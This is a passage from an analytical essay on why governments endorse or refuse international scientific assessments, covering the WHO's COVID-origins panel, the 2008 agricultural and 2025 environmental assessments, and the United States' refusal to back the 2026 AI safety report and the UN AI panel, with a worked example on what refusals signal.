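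SAGO considered four explanations. It found no evidence that frozen goods had brought the virus to Wuhan, and none that favoured deliberate manipulation in a laboratory over natural evolution. It judged that the available evidence best supported spread from animals to people, though it could not say where or when this had happened. It could not assess the fourth explanation, an accident in a laboratory or during field research, so could neither confirm it nor rule it out.

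The WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold at markets in Wuhan, and information about work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories (WHO, 2025). SAGO's own list specifies more than 500 sequences and includes the health records of laboratory staff. China had shared none of this with either the WHO or SAGO. SAGO had also recommended an independent review of the laboratories, but wrote that nobody had carried one out "despite numerous advocacy attempts".

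China nevertheless took part in the assessment. Scientists and officials from four Chinese institutions gave presentations to SAGO, and one SAGO member came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. China had also hosted WHO missions in 2020 and 2021 and had agreed the terms of the second with the WHO. On the second mission's recommendation, Chinese researchers tested 43,850 stored blood samples from Wuhan and reported no sign of infection before December 2019. China's government says it has shared what it knows.

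A government that cooperates selectively can distort an assessment more than one that stays away, because it chooses which evidence the experts see. SAGO could weigh the evidence from the Wuhan market because researchers had published much of it, but much of the evidence for or against a laboratory accident would be in records that only Chinese institutions hold. An animal origin is therefore the best supported explanation only among those SAGO could examine. The panel also had to relay some Chinese results without checking them, including a report that no stored animal samples from before the first human cases had tested positive.

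A government that withholds records might be hiding an accident or an embarrassing trade in wild animals, or it might simply object to foreign inspectors. SAGO noted that nobody had offered evidence of a laboratory incident beyond speculation, but the people best placed to find such evidence had not let SAGO look for it. SAGO could therefore neither clear nor implicate the laboratories, and readers who already suspected an accident had little reason to change their minds.

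Four of SAGO's 27 members asked not to be listed as authors on the report. Three were from China, Russia and Cambodia, and the fourth, Carlos Morel, resigned two weeks before publication. SAGO gave no reasons. The members served as individuals, so these were not formal acts by their governments. In *COVID's origins*, an article in Nature, 23 of the original members later repeated that there could be no certainty without more data.

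Like China, Germany and the United States held back information. The WHO had asked both for information, but SAGO lacked access to important intelligence reports from each, according to Health Policy Watch's *Animal Source Most Likely Origin of SARS-CoV2 But Findings Inconclusive*. SAGO read the summaries that American intelligence agencies had published, but it had no raw data from any source. It complained that scientists and government agencies had reached opposing views, often without presenting the data behind them.

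In 2024, Republicans and Democrats on one US House subcommittee issued rival reports on the origin of COVID-19. The Republicans favoured a laboratory origin, and the Democrats wrote that both main explanations remained plausible. Politicians could cite the report that suited them, as they could with the national ozone reports of the 1970s. A joint assessment ended this for ozone because scientists everywhere could obtain the measurements. SAGO was also a joint assessment, but it could not obtain the records. Assessors of AI face the same difficulty where companies hold the evidence.

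### The Pandemic Agreement, the Health Regulations and the American exit

COVID-19 also led governments to negotiate new rules, and some refused them. On 19 May 2025 a committee of the WHO's annual assembly approved the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preparing for and responding to pandemics, by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists the abstaining countries as Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. None of them blocked the treaty the next day, when the full assembly adopted it by consensus.

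Slovakia asked for a vote on the WHO pandemic agreement because its prime minister, who is sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines, wanted his country to challenge the agreement, according to Reuters' *World Health Organization Members Vote in Favour of Global Pandemic Agreement* (2025). Slovakia then abstained, and the United States, which had announced in January that it was leaving the WHO, did not vote.

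Those 11 abstentions don't reliably predict how the same governments treat scientific bodies. Five of the 11 belong to the EU, which welcomed the UN's AI panel nine months later, and only Paraguay voted against the panel's members. A government may abstain on a treaty about vaccines and pathogen samples because of domestic politics or the cost of complying, and neither arises when it backs a panel that only writes reports.

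No government has yet had the chance to sign the agreement or refuse to, because it cannot open for signature until governments adopt an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Governments missed their original deadline of May 2026, and the assembly extended the talks by up to a year. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published in November, they confirmed that they were aiming for May 2027.

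The International Health Regulations, which set rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks, already bind nearly every country, and amendments take effect automatically for any government that does not object by a deadline. The Biden administration joined the consensus that adopted a set of amendments in 2024, but the Trump administration formally rejected them on 18 July 2025. The health department (HHS) and the State Department said in a joint statement that the amendments would otherwise have bound the United States even after it left the WHO. Because silence would have counted as acceptance, the rejection had to be deliberate, whereas a country's absence from the AI safety report's list may not be.

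The two departments objected that the amendments gave the WHO too much influence over American health policy, used vague terms and pushed countries towards digital health documents. They also said the amendments did too little about the WHO's exposure to political influence and censorship, especially from China. These objections concern authority and procedure rather than any scientific finding.

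The United States completed its departure from the WHO on 22 January 2026, two weeks after ordering its withdrawal from the IPCC and dozens of other bodies. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) cites the organisation's mishandling of the pandemic, its failure to reform, and its inability to show independence from its members' political influence. China did limit what the WHO could find out, as the American complaint implies. But the WHO also published SAGO's report, which named China as the country that had not provided the missing records, and its Director-General repeated the charge the same day, which an organisation under China's control would hardly have done.

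## Two finished assessments that some governments would not endorse

Governments can also refuse an assessment after the experts have finished it, as the United States did with the 2026 safety report. The closest precedents are two large assessments outside AI. In 2008 the United States, Canada and Australia would not fully approve a report on world agriculture that 58 other governments approved. In October 2025 a larger group of governments objected to the summary of the UN's main environmental report, and the report came out without an agreed summary. Robert Watson, who had led the ozone assessments, directed the agricultural assessment and co-chaired the environmental one.

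### The agricultural assessment of 2008

The World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization launched the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) in 2002, and five other international bodies joined them as sponsors. They asked how research and farming knowledge could reduce hunger and poverty without exhausting the land. About 400 authors wrote a global report, five regional reports and a synthesis. Governments held 30 seats on the project's governing bureau, and companies, farmers' groups, consumer groups and campaign organisations held another 30.

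Agrochemical companies, including Syngenta, left IAASTD some months before the final meeting. They complained that the drafts stressed the risks of genetically modified crops and gave too little weight to the benefits. Unlike the ozone panels, IAASTD was not tied to a treaty, so a company lost little by leaving.

Governments approved the global report's summary "in detail" at a meeting in Johannesburg from 7 to 11 April 2008, according to a note in IAASTD's *Summary for decision makers of the global report* (2009). The procedure resembled the IPCC's line-by-line approval. A government that still disliked the result could have a general reservation printed alongside the others' approval.

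The published volumes therefore record several levels of endorsement. In IAASTD's *Statement by Governments*, all the countries present "welcome the work" and accept that the reports offer a "diversity of views on some issues". Below this joint statement, the global report lists the 58 governments that approved it and then the three that "did not fully approve" it. The 58 include the United Kingdom, which approved only a few months after the meeting. Ishii-Eiteman and Li Ching (2008), two of the lead authors, note this delay in *The IAASTD Report* and write that the other three governments had not approved the assessment, which is harsher than the printed wording. Both descriptions are defensible, because the three governments welcomed the project but withheld approval of its text.

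### What the reservations objected to

In a reservation printed in an annex to IAASTD's *Agriculture at a Crossroads* (2009), Australia called the assessment timely and important. Its one reason for holding back was that it "cannot agree with all assertions and options in the report". IAASTD's *Reservations on Synthesis Report* shows that Australia entered practically the same words against the synthesis report. The wording is too general to show which passages Australia wanted corrected.

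In IAASTD's *Reservations on NAE Report*, on the regional volume for North America and Europe, Canada expressed reservations about "balanced presentation, policy suggestions and other assertions and ambiguities", but still recommended that governments consider the reports. The United States wrote that it had substantive concerns about each report and could not endorse them without qualification.

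The sharper disagreements are in a list of objections to individual passages of the synthesis report's executive summary. The United States and China both objected that the section on biotechnology was not balanced or comprehensive. The United States also proposed its own sentence on opening agricultural markets to foreign competition, and joined Canada in rewording one on help for poor countries that open their markets.

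China approved the report despite making the same complaint about the biotechnology section as the United States, so that section alone cannot explain why the United States withheld approval. American objections on trade may have been decisive, or the United States may have had a stricter standard for approving any report, but the reservation doesn't show which.

Most governments that stayed off the list gave no reason. Ten governments accepted the regional volume, according to IAASTD, and Canada and the United States entered reservations. Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, all large farming countries, appear on neither list. Readers can find out at least roughly why Canada held back, but a missing name is as hard to interpret here as on the safety report's list.

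### What became of IAASTD

The reservations did not change the text that the other governments had approved, and Island Press published it in 2009. It is hard to establish how much governments then used it. Those that refused to endorse the report were still formally free to use it, and Australia wrote that it would draw on it when setting its research priorities. The 58 governments that approved the report had no obligation to act on it.

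Much of the IAASTD's traceable influence within the UN came through people who had worked on it. Hans Herren, one of its two co-chairs, led the agriculture chapter of the UN Environment Programme's 2011 report on the green economy. A German foundation that campaigns for sustainable farming keeps the IAASTD texts online. In 2020 Herren and other former participants published a book of updates, but no government or UN body has commissioned a second edition of the assessment.

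The three reservations probably hurt the chances of a second IAASTD, since the United States, Canada and Australia are among the world's largest food exporters, but there are other explanations for why none followed. The sponsors had set up IAASTD as a single exercise, and no treaty or timetable called for another. The World Bank had also published its own flagship report on agriculture six months before Johannesburg, and that report was more hopeful about trade and biotechnology. In 2009 governments reformed the UN's Committee on World Food Security and gave it a standing panel of experts, which took over part of IAASTD's job. The panel's reports do not need government approval.

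### The seventh Global Environment Outlook

UNEP has published its *Global Environment Outlook* since 1997. Governments ordered the seventh edition, GEO-7, in March 2022. According to UNEP's *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future*, 287 experts from 82 countries contributed, more than 800 reviewers commented, and 56 review editors checked that the authors had dealt with the comments fairly. Governments reviewed drafts of the summary for policymakers twice before meeting to approve it, so its main messages cannot have surprised them.

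Governments had also asked for a report that would be hard to agree on, because the scoping document told the authors to assess "solutions pathways" and give policymakers guidance on practical steps. So besides describing the state of the environment, the authors called for a rapid move away from coal, oil and gas, and suggested taxes on meat, subsidies for plant-based food and a universal basic income. They estimated that fossil fuels and industrial farming cause $45 trillion of damage a year. Few governments would have agreed with all of this.

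Delegates from around 70 countries met in Nairobi from 27 to 31 October 2025 to approve the summary, but failed to reach the required consensus. According to AFP journalists who saw the minutes, Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels (eNCA, *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report*). Other countries objected to language on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies. A Guardian article republished by Witness Radio lists Saudi Arabia, Iran, Russia, Turkey and Argentina as objectors, and includes plastics and eating less meat among the disputed subjects.

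The accounts differ on how much the United States mattered. It sent no delegation and joined by teleconference at the end. In a BBC story republished by Kapital FM, *UN Report ‘Hijacked’ By US, Others On Fossil Fuels* (2025), Watson said the Americans then stated that they could not agree with most of the report, and he complained that a small number of countries had "hijacked the process". SDG News reported that participants thought the Trump administration had played a decisive role. Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, remembered the United States as "quite quiet" until its final statement and said that several countries had significant disagreements. If she is right, the summary was probably in serious trouble before the Americans spoke, and their statement removed any remaining chance of a late deal.

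IPCC authors often weaken their wording to save a text, but the authors here were unwilling to water down their findings, according to the BBC. David Broadstock, one of the lead authors, was astonished that governments still wanted to expand oil production. "It's kind of pretty obvious," he said of the pollution that burning oil causes.

UNEP launched the report on 9 December 2025 during the UN Environment Assembly, the meeting in Nairobi where all UN members set UNEP's policy. According to SDG Knowledge Hub, it was released as a full text of about 1,240 pages, an executive summary and a set of key messages. Ministers can still read a short version, but governments did not negotiate it.

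### How the missing summary affected the Environment Assembly

The Assembly was already negotiating when the report came out. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) describes a long argument over whether one of the Assembly's decisions should mention GEO-7. Several delegations objected that governments had not approved the summary. Others wanted the reference to show policymakers that the report mattered. The delegates deleted it. The failure in October gave opponents a procedural reason to keep the report out of the December decision without having to dispute any finding.

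The ministers' joint declaration welcomed the launch of GEO-7, a gesture about as limited as the one the IPCC's 1.5°C report received at Katowice. The United States dissociated itself from the declaration and from every decision and resolution of the session, but it did not single out the report. It objected to the Assembly's direction, including "climate change theater" and new mandates for UNEP. Iran pointed to "shortcomings" in GEO-7 and reminded delegates that members had not adopted its summary, according to Chatterjee (2025), in *UNEA-7 reaffirms Rio principles, advances global environmental action*.

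Governments that supported the report could only issue their own statements. When the October talks closed, the United Kingdom spoke for 28 countries about "diversion attempts to question the scientific nature of this process". In December Switzerland spoke for 58 states, including Australia, Canada, Japan and Ukraine, and for the EU. They regretted the trouble over the summary and argued that science should inform policy "without ever becoming policy prescriptive". That principle is an awkward defence of GEO-7, because its commissioners had asked for policy guidance.

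Andersen called the outcome regrettable, but she defended the right of governments to disagree and hoped that they had not set a precedent. Henri Rueff, a coordinating lead author, was more pessimistic. In *We need stronger international cooperation, not less*, an interview with the Centre for Development and Environment, he said that it was becoming harder to have an impact "because all the agendas are highly politicized".

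### Reservations compared with a blocked summary

Several governments took opposite sides in the two cases:

| Government | Agricultural assessment, 2008 | GEO-7, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Entered reservations | Objected to the summary by teleconference |
| Canada | Entered reservations | Helped to fund the report and joined the Swiss statement |
| Australia | Entered reservations | Joined the Swiss statement |
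| Saudi Arabia, Iran, Turkey | Approved | Objected to the summary |
| United Kingdom | Approved a few months late | Helped to fund the report and spoke for 28 countries against the "diversion attempts" |

Of these governments, only the United States withheld its endorsement both times. In 2008 it negotiated for a week and then put its concerns in writing. In 2025 it stayed away from the negotiations and rejected most of the result. The others seem to have reacted to the subject. Canada and Australia, which export food, disliked a report that was sceptical about farm trade, while Saudi Arabia and Iran, which export oil, disliked one that called for an end to fossil fuels. A government's response to one assessment is therefore a poor guide to its response to the next.

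In 2008 dissent mostly affected the governments that dissented. Their names and reasons went into an annex, while the 58 others kept a summary that they had negotiated and could quote. In 2025 the objections of a minority left every government without a summary, including the 28 that had protested.

Reservations might not have saved the GEO-7 summary. IAASTD had three dissenters, all content for the others to go ahead. Press accounts name six governments that objected in Nairobi on half a dozen subjects, and a summary with that many exceptions would have carried less weight. More importantly, a reservation lets a government keep its own name off a text, but the others can still approve the text and cite it in negotiations over fossil fuels or plastics. Under a consensus rule, a government that wants to prevent that does better by blocking the text.

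GEO-7 lost its place in at least one Assembly decision because it had no agreed summary. Any wider effect is still a prediction. The BBC wrote that the lack of government support weakened the report's impact, and delegates in Nairobi doubted that policymakers would use findings without an agreed summary, but both made these judgements in the month of the launch.

The loss also had a benefit. GEO-7 kept its call to phase out fossil fuels, whereas an approved summary would probably have been vaguer on energy, as the IPCC's was after Interlaken. Governments have had the report for only a year, so it is too early to tell whether they will use a plain, unapproved text more than they would have used a vague, approved one.

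## What a refusal signals and how to tell the motives apart

The United States withheld its endorsement from the agricultural assessment in 2008, from GEO-7 in 2025 and from the safety report in 2026, and explained itself less each time. A refusal alone does not show whether a government disputes the science or has fallen out with the organisation that published it. But each motive should also lead to other behaviour that outsiders can observe.

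### Motives for refusing

The table lists seven motives, with the evidence an observer would expect if each were the real one and a case that seems to fit it.

| Motive | Evidence to expect | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the findings | Comments on particular passages, a dissent note, proposed rewording | American and Canadian objections to single passages in 2008 |
| Objection to the body's mandate | The same complaint before and after the body reports, and little interest in its wording | American opposition to the UN's AI panel |
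| Objection to the members | A named person, and support for the body without that person | Ukraine's abstention in February 2026 |
| Fear that findings will lead to regulation | The government lets the report pass but resists any text that would put it to use | The four governments that would only "note" the IPCC's 1.5°C report |
| Rivalry with the sponsor | Support for a competing forum on the same subject | The separate American and Chinese AI initiatives of mid-2026 |
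| General retreat from international bodies | Refusals on unrelated subjects in the same months, for similar reasons | The American order of January 2026 to leave 66 bodies |
| A wish to please a domestic audience | More publicity at home than effort in the negotiations | Slovakia's call for a vote on the Pandemic Agreement |

Governments often have several motives at once, so it helps to ask what change would have won their support. Ukraine would presumably have voted for the UN panel if it had not included a Russian nominee. A government that disputes a finding might accept a corrected version, while one that resents the sponsor might accept the original wording from someone else. If no change to the text, membership or sponsor would have helped, the motive is more likely to be domestic politics or a general retreat from international cooperation.

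Disagreement with the findings and fear of regulation are the hardest motives to tell apart, because a government that expects unwelcome rules has a reason to attack the science behind them. The form of the objection helps a little, since a government that thinks a sentence is wrong will normally say what the right figure is. At Interlaken, India asked the IPCC to delete a sentence on carbon dioxide levels, arguing that it gave policymakers nothing to act on, but did not call the sentence false.

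### Motives for endorsing

Endorsement is no easier to interpret. Some governments endorse assessments because they want standing, and they tend to take on visible roles. Spain helped steer the resolution creating the UN panel through the General Assembly and, on the day of the vote, offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting, according to the United Nations. Writing a foreword to the safety report may serve the same purpose.

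Other states want access to expertise. Advisers to the safety report see its drafts, which is more useful to a country with few AI specialists than to one with many. A government with this motive is likely to send a working specialist and use what that person learns.

A government that wants influence over the text will probably comment in detail and keep attending, as Saudi Arabia has at the IPCC for more than 30 years. Governments have little control over the wording of the AI assessments, so they try to influence the scope. India's ambassador to the UN told the panel's co-chairs in June that their work must stay "firmly anchored in the mandate" that governments had agreed (Parvathaneni (2026), in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*).

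Development aims explain much of the support for the UN panel. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries and China, welcomed the 40 names and said the group had always wanted a "transparent, inclusive, and merit-based" selection with regional diversity (G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026)). China's request for capacity-building also suggests development aims. A state with these aims may support the panel without having a view on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

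Finally, a government may endorse an assessment because doing so commits it to almost nothing. The safety report endorses no policy, so a nomination leaves a government free to do as it likes. Support of this kind should disappear when endorsement would commit the government to more. That may be why five governments on the safety report's list did not sign the September 2026 call for mandatory testing when it launched.

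### The American vote against the UN panel

In February 2026 the American representative objected to the UN panel, citing sovereignty, the UN's mandate and economic competition. She did not dispute any findings, but this means little because the panel had not yet made any.

Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports more of the speech by Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US Mission, than the UN's summary does. She said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that the United States would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained about "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel. Her speech touches on four of the motives in the table: mandate, members, regulation and rivalry.

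The complaint about selection is the weakest of the four. Lovelace doesn't object to any particular member in either account of the meeting, and the United States had declared its opposition to all multilateral AI governance months before the Assembly considered the 40 names. Acheson's critical account, *US Mission to the UN Takes Aim at Human Rights* (2026), reports that the US Mission published a paper at the end of December rejecting, among much else, any international body's power to impose centralised mandates on AI.

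The mandate objection fits this history better, but it does not fully explain a vote against. India was also concerned that the panel might exceed its mandate, but it backed the panel and reminded the co-chairs of their terms.

Fear of regulation and rivalry with China were probably the deciding motives for the US refusal. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had complained that international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" and that Chinese companies had influenced some of them, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). At the June 2026 summit where the United States launched its own declaration on AI, the Deputy Secretary of State, Christopher Landau, dismissed "the myth of AI global governance", whether through the UN or the organisation China was setting up in Shanghai (IANS's *US rejects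 global AI governance* (2026)). China had voted for the UN panel, so American officials could easily see it as serving a rival's interests even though the UN sponsored it.

The vote also fits a wider pattern. The United States opposed 170 of the 187 resolutions that the General Assembly passed by recorded vote in 2025, 43 of them alone, according to a Japanese broadcaster's count in News Arena's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026). Some of the subjects it has opposed were harmless. The United Nations reported that in 2025 the American delegate said he would ask for a vote on an International Day for Judicial Well-being and oppose it. In March 2026, a month after the vote on the AI panel, the Assembly adopted an International Wellness Day by 143 votes to 1 (UN General Assembly's *International Wellness Day* (2026)).

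Paraguay, the only country besides the United States to oppose the AI panel's members, voted for the wellness day, so it evidently does not copy every American vote. That makes its unexplained opposition to the panel more surprising than the American opposition. Paraguay may have wanted to please Washington on a subject Washington cares about, or it may have had its own objection to the panel, but a single comparison is not enough to tell which.

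In December 2025, the US Mission to the UN explained why it had refused to negotiate on many human rights and social resolutions and then opposed them. It wrote that its votes "did not signal an argument over the merits of certain noble causes" but rejected a "performative exercise" (reprinted in Human Rights Voices, *U.S. Explanations of Positions on UNGA 80 Third Committee Resolutions*, 2025).

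### The withdrawal from 66 organisations as a test

If a general retreat fully explained the American refusals, the United States should be leaving scientific bodies of every kind. One test is President Trump's memorandum of 7 January 2026, which ordered the withdrawal from the IPCC. It covers 35 organisations outside the UN and 31 within it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) cites sovereignty, wasted money, and opposition to "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs".

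Parts of the list look like a general retreat. The version printed in the Federal Register includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and a forum of European highway research laboratories. None of these resembles a world government, and the administration probably just wanted to stop paying for them.

The scientific bodies on the list are more alike because they all work on climate or nature, where the administration opposes the policies that the findings tend to support. They include the IPCC, its biodiversity counterpart (IPBES), the International Union for Conservation of Nature and the Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research.

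Several other bodies that produce or rely on scientific evidence are missing from the list:

- the World Meteorological Organization, which coordinates weather and climate data
- the International Atomic Energy Agency
- the OECD, which itself nominated an adviser to the 2026 safety report
- the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR)

UNSCEAR is the closest of these to the AI panel, because it reviews research on a hazardous technology and reports to the General Assembly. If the administration believed that the UN should not assess technological risks, it would presumably have wanted to leave UNSCEAR too.

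The memorandum is therefore evidence of a selective retreat. The administration finds it easy to leave international bodies, but the scientific ones it has left are mostly those whose findings could support rules it opposes. AI fits that pattern better than radiation does. However, the administration may have spared UNSCEAR because the committee is small and little known, or because governments settled most of their arguments about nuclear testing long ago.

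The list is also only a snapshot from January. Trump wrote that he was still reviewing further findings from the Secretary of State, so a body's absence from the list did not guarantee that the United States would stay. The list omits the WHO because the United States was already leaving it under a separate order.

### The missing American name on the safety report

The reasons Lovelace gave at the UN do not explain why the United States left the safety report, which the UN does not control.

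Rivalry with the sponsors is an unlikely motive, because Britain is a close ally and the United States endorsed the Indian summit's declaration later that month. A wish to please voters does not fit well either, because a government with that motive would probably have publicised the decision, and the administration made no announcement.

The remaining explanations are disagreement with the content, fear of how others might use it, and a habit of staying out of international AI documents. Bengio's account that the United States commented on earlier versions counts against habit alone, because a government that had already decided to refuse would have had little reason to comment. But technical staff could have sent those comments before political appointees considered whether the country's name should appear.

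The United States does not deny that AI is risky. The Commerce Department, which supplied the American adviser in 2025, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre oversees an interagency group that tests new models for national security risks, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told an audience in Washington that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He said it was still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, Nextgov reported.

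By late September the United States had reached a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents. Around the same time, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The administration seems to accept that some AI risks are real and wants to handle them itself or in small groups. A government with that position could refuse to endorse a broad scientific report even if it believed most of the contents.

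### Ukraine's abstention and Britain's refusal in Paris

Ukraine's abstention on the UN panel is the easiest of these cases to interpret. Ukraine backed the panel and objected only to the Russian nominee, whom the Associated Press identifies as Andrei Neznamov, an expert on AI regulation and ethics. Ukraine's war with Russia is enough to explain the objection, so we can't infer from the abstention whether Ukraine would regulate AI developers.

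In February 2025, Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which was not a scientific assessment. Many news reports paired this refusal with the American one. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*, for example, ran before either government had explained itself and described them as jointly snubbing a text on safe AI. But Britain objected that the text was too vague, which was not the American complaint. Britain was also running the safety report at the time and kept backing it afterwards, so its refusal did not mean it had turned against scientific assessment of AI risk.

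The British refusal seems to have concerned the text. If Britain had wanted to avoid embarrassing the new American administration, it should have followed the United States on other occasions, and in February 2026 it did not. It is unclear, however, what kind of text would have satisfied the government. Britain said it wanted more precision, so it might have been expected to sign the more specific call of September 2026, but it did not sign at launch. The comparison is imperfect because Britain had a different prime minister by then.

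### Costly signals and cheap talk

A government's statement is informative only if a government with different intentions would have acted differently. Political scientists call an act a costly signal if it would be too damaging for a government that did not mean it. Cheap talk is their term for statements that have no consequences for the government making them.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by paying in advance, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whether or not a war follows. They can also tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders who send either kind of signal always follow through if another state challenges them. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea of tying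 hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in the 1950s about how the United States could make its threats to defend distant allies believable.

A government that names an adviser to the safety report pays only for some of that person's time and makes no promise that voters could hold it to. Britain's payment for the secretariat is a sunk cost, though a small one for a national government. A law on frontier models would commit a government much more firmly than any endorsement.

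Cheap talk can be informative. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) draws on a result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed that such messages can carry more precise information the more closely the two sides' interests match. Britain can learn something when Canada endorses the safety report, because Canada has little reason to mislead Britain about AI. The United States and China are competing over the technology, so each will learn much less from the other's endorsement.

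Refusing usually does a government more diplomatic harm than endorsing, because it makes the government stand out and annoys its partners. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, said that the United States had "sacrificed a lot of influence in the UN system" by opposing so much, according to News Arena. But each further refusal does less harm. After the United States had cast 170 votes against, its vote against the AI panel can hardly have damaged its reputation much further.

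### A worked example with invented numbers

How much an observer can learn from a refusal depends mostly on how often each kind of government refuses. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a state will pass no binding frontier rules, meaning enforceable legal duties on the developers of the most capable models. Suppose also that states that will not pass such rules refuse to endorse assessments 30 percent of the time, while states that will pass them refuse 5 percent of the time.

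In a hypothetical group of 100 states like this one, 60 will pass no rules, and 18 of those refuse. The other 40 will pass rules, and 2 of those refuse. Of the 20 states that refuse, 18 will pass no rules, so after a refusal the observer should be 90 percent confident, up from 60, that this state will pass no rules.

The other 80 states endorse, and 42 of them will still pass no rules. An endorsement should therefore lower the belief that a state will pass no rules only from 60 to about 53 percent. Endorsing is weaker evidence than refusing because most states in both groups endorse, while the few that refuse mostly belong to the group that will pass no rules.

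Suppose instead that the government refuses nearly everything, 90 percent of the time if it plans no rules and 80 percent of the time if it plans some. Out of 100 such states, 54 would refuse and plan no rules, and 32 would refuse and plan some. A refusal then raises the probability that a state plans no rules only from 60 percent to about 63 percent (54 out of 86).

| Invented figures | Rarely refuses | Refuses nearly everything |
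|---|---|---|
| Refuses if it will pass no binding rules | 30% | 90% |
| Refuses if it will pass them | 5% | 80% |
| Belief in no binding rules before the decision | 60% | 60% |
| Belief after a refusal | 90% | 63% |
| Belief after an endorsement | 53% | 43% |

The last row shows that an endorsement from a habitual refuser lowers the belief by 17 points, compared with about 7 for one from an ordinary state.

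The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two refusal rates. In the first column, a state that will pass no rules is six times as likely to refuse as one that will pass them. In the second, it is only about 1.1 times as likely. If the ratio is 1, as it probably is for Ukraine's abstention, the refusal should not change our belief about whether the state will pass rules.

An observer can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Two independent refusals from the first kind of state would raise the belief from 60 to 98 percent. But the United States refused the safety report and the UN panel within nine days, under the same administration and probably for overlapping reasons, so the second refusal adds much less evidence than the first.

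The American voting record suggests that the UN vote may be weak evidence, though how weak depends on which votes one counts. The United States opposed 91 percent of the resolutions that went to a recorded vote in 2025. If it refuses that often overall, a refusal could raise a 60 percent belief that it plans no rules to at most 66 percent, even if a government with that plan would always refuse. The upper limit is the earlier belief divided by the overall refusal rate.

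But the Assembly also adopted more than a hundred resolutions without a vote, and counting those brings the American rate below 60 percent. They probably belong in the comparison, because the panel's members would have been appointed without a vote if the United States had not asked for one. The lower rate puts no useful limit on how much can be inferred from the American vote, so the vote may be more informative than the 91 percent suggests.

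How much an observer learns from a refusal also depends on what they already believed. The American administration had made its position fairly clear in July 2025, when it published an action plan against burdensome AI rules. Someone who was already 95 percent confident would reach only 99 percent after a refusal, even with the six-to-one ratio. Observers learn most from a refusal when a government's plans are still unclear.

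### The objection that stated reasons are strategic

Governments choose their public reasons for effect, so those reasons may reveal nothing about their motives. A government that dislikes a report's findings has good cause to talk about mandates instead, because scientists can rebut a false claim about evidence but not a claim about sovereignty. On this view, the administration may have rejected the science of AI risk all along and chosen a more respectable reason for refusing.

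Trump's later remarks give the objection some force, because they dispute the substance of a risk that both assessments discuss. In a speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, he called proposals for international AI oversight a "globalist scheme" and said that the people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all". Earlier that month he had called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" (Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

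An observer can test a government's stated reasons without believing them, because each reason implies predictions about what the government will do elsewhere. If the UN's mandate were the real problem, the United States should have stayed in an assessment that the UN does not run. It left that one too, so the mandate cannot be the whole explanation, whatever officials privately thought.

The United States also tends to name its objections to a text. When the Assembly adopted a climate resolution in May 2026, the American delegate said that it "amplifies legal errors" in an opinion of the International Court of Justice and explained which error she meant, according to E&E News' *UN climate resolution passes despite US opposition*. In its *Explanation of vote* to the Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States listed 16 draft resolutions with wording it would not accept, mostly on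 development goals and gender. It named no error in the safety report, which is some evidence that the findings were not its main complaint. The evidence is weak because UN meetings invite governments to explain their votes, while a government that drops off the safety report's list has no such occasion.

Trump made his "hoax" comment in September in reply to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had asked developers to slow down. He was not responding to either assessment, and both cover many dangers besides human extinction. Meanwhile, his government kept testing models and negotiated with China about AI incidents. This conduct is harder to fake than speeches, and it suggests more concern about AI risk than his speeches do.

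The objection does show that nobody can confidently infer the private motive from a speech. The American comments on drafts of the 2026 safety report would be better evidence than anything officials have said since, because whoever wrote them was not yet defending a refusal in public.

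## Does declining to endorse predict weaker regulation?

The United States dropped off the safety report's list in February 2026, and it has no federal law that binds the developers of the most capable AI models. Connecting these two facts could mean making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

Refusal to endorse could be linked to weaker regulation in three ways. There is an association if governments that refuse tend to have weaker rules at the time. Refusal also forecasts weaker regulation if knowing about it improves predictions of a government's later rules, even for someone who already knows its current policy. It causes weaker regulation if the same government would have regulated more had it endorsed. A refusal could accompany weak rules, and even forecast them, without causing them, for example if a dislike of regulation explains both.

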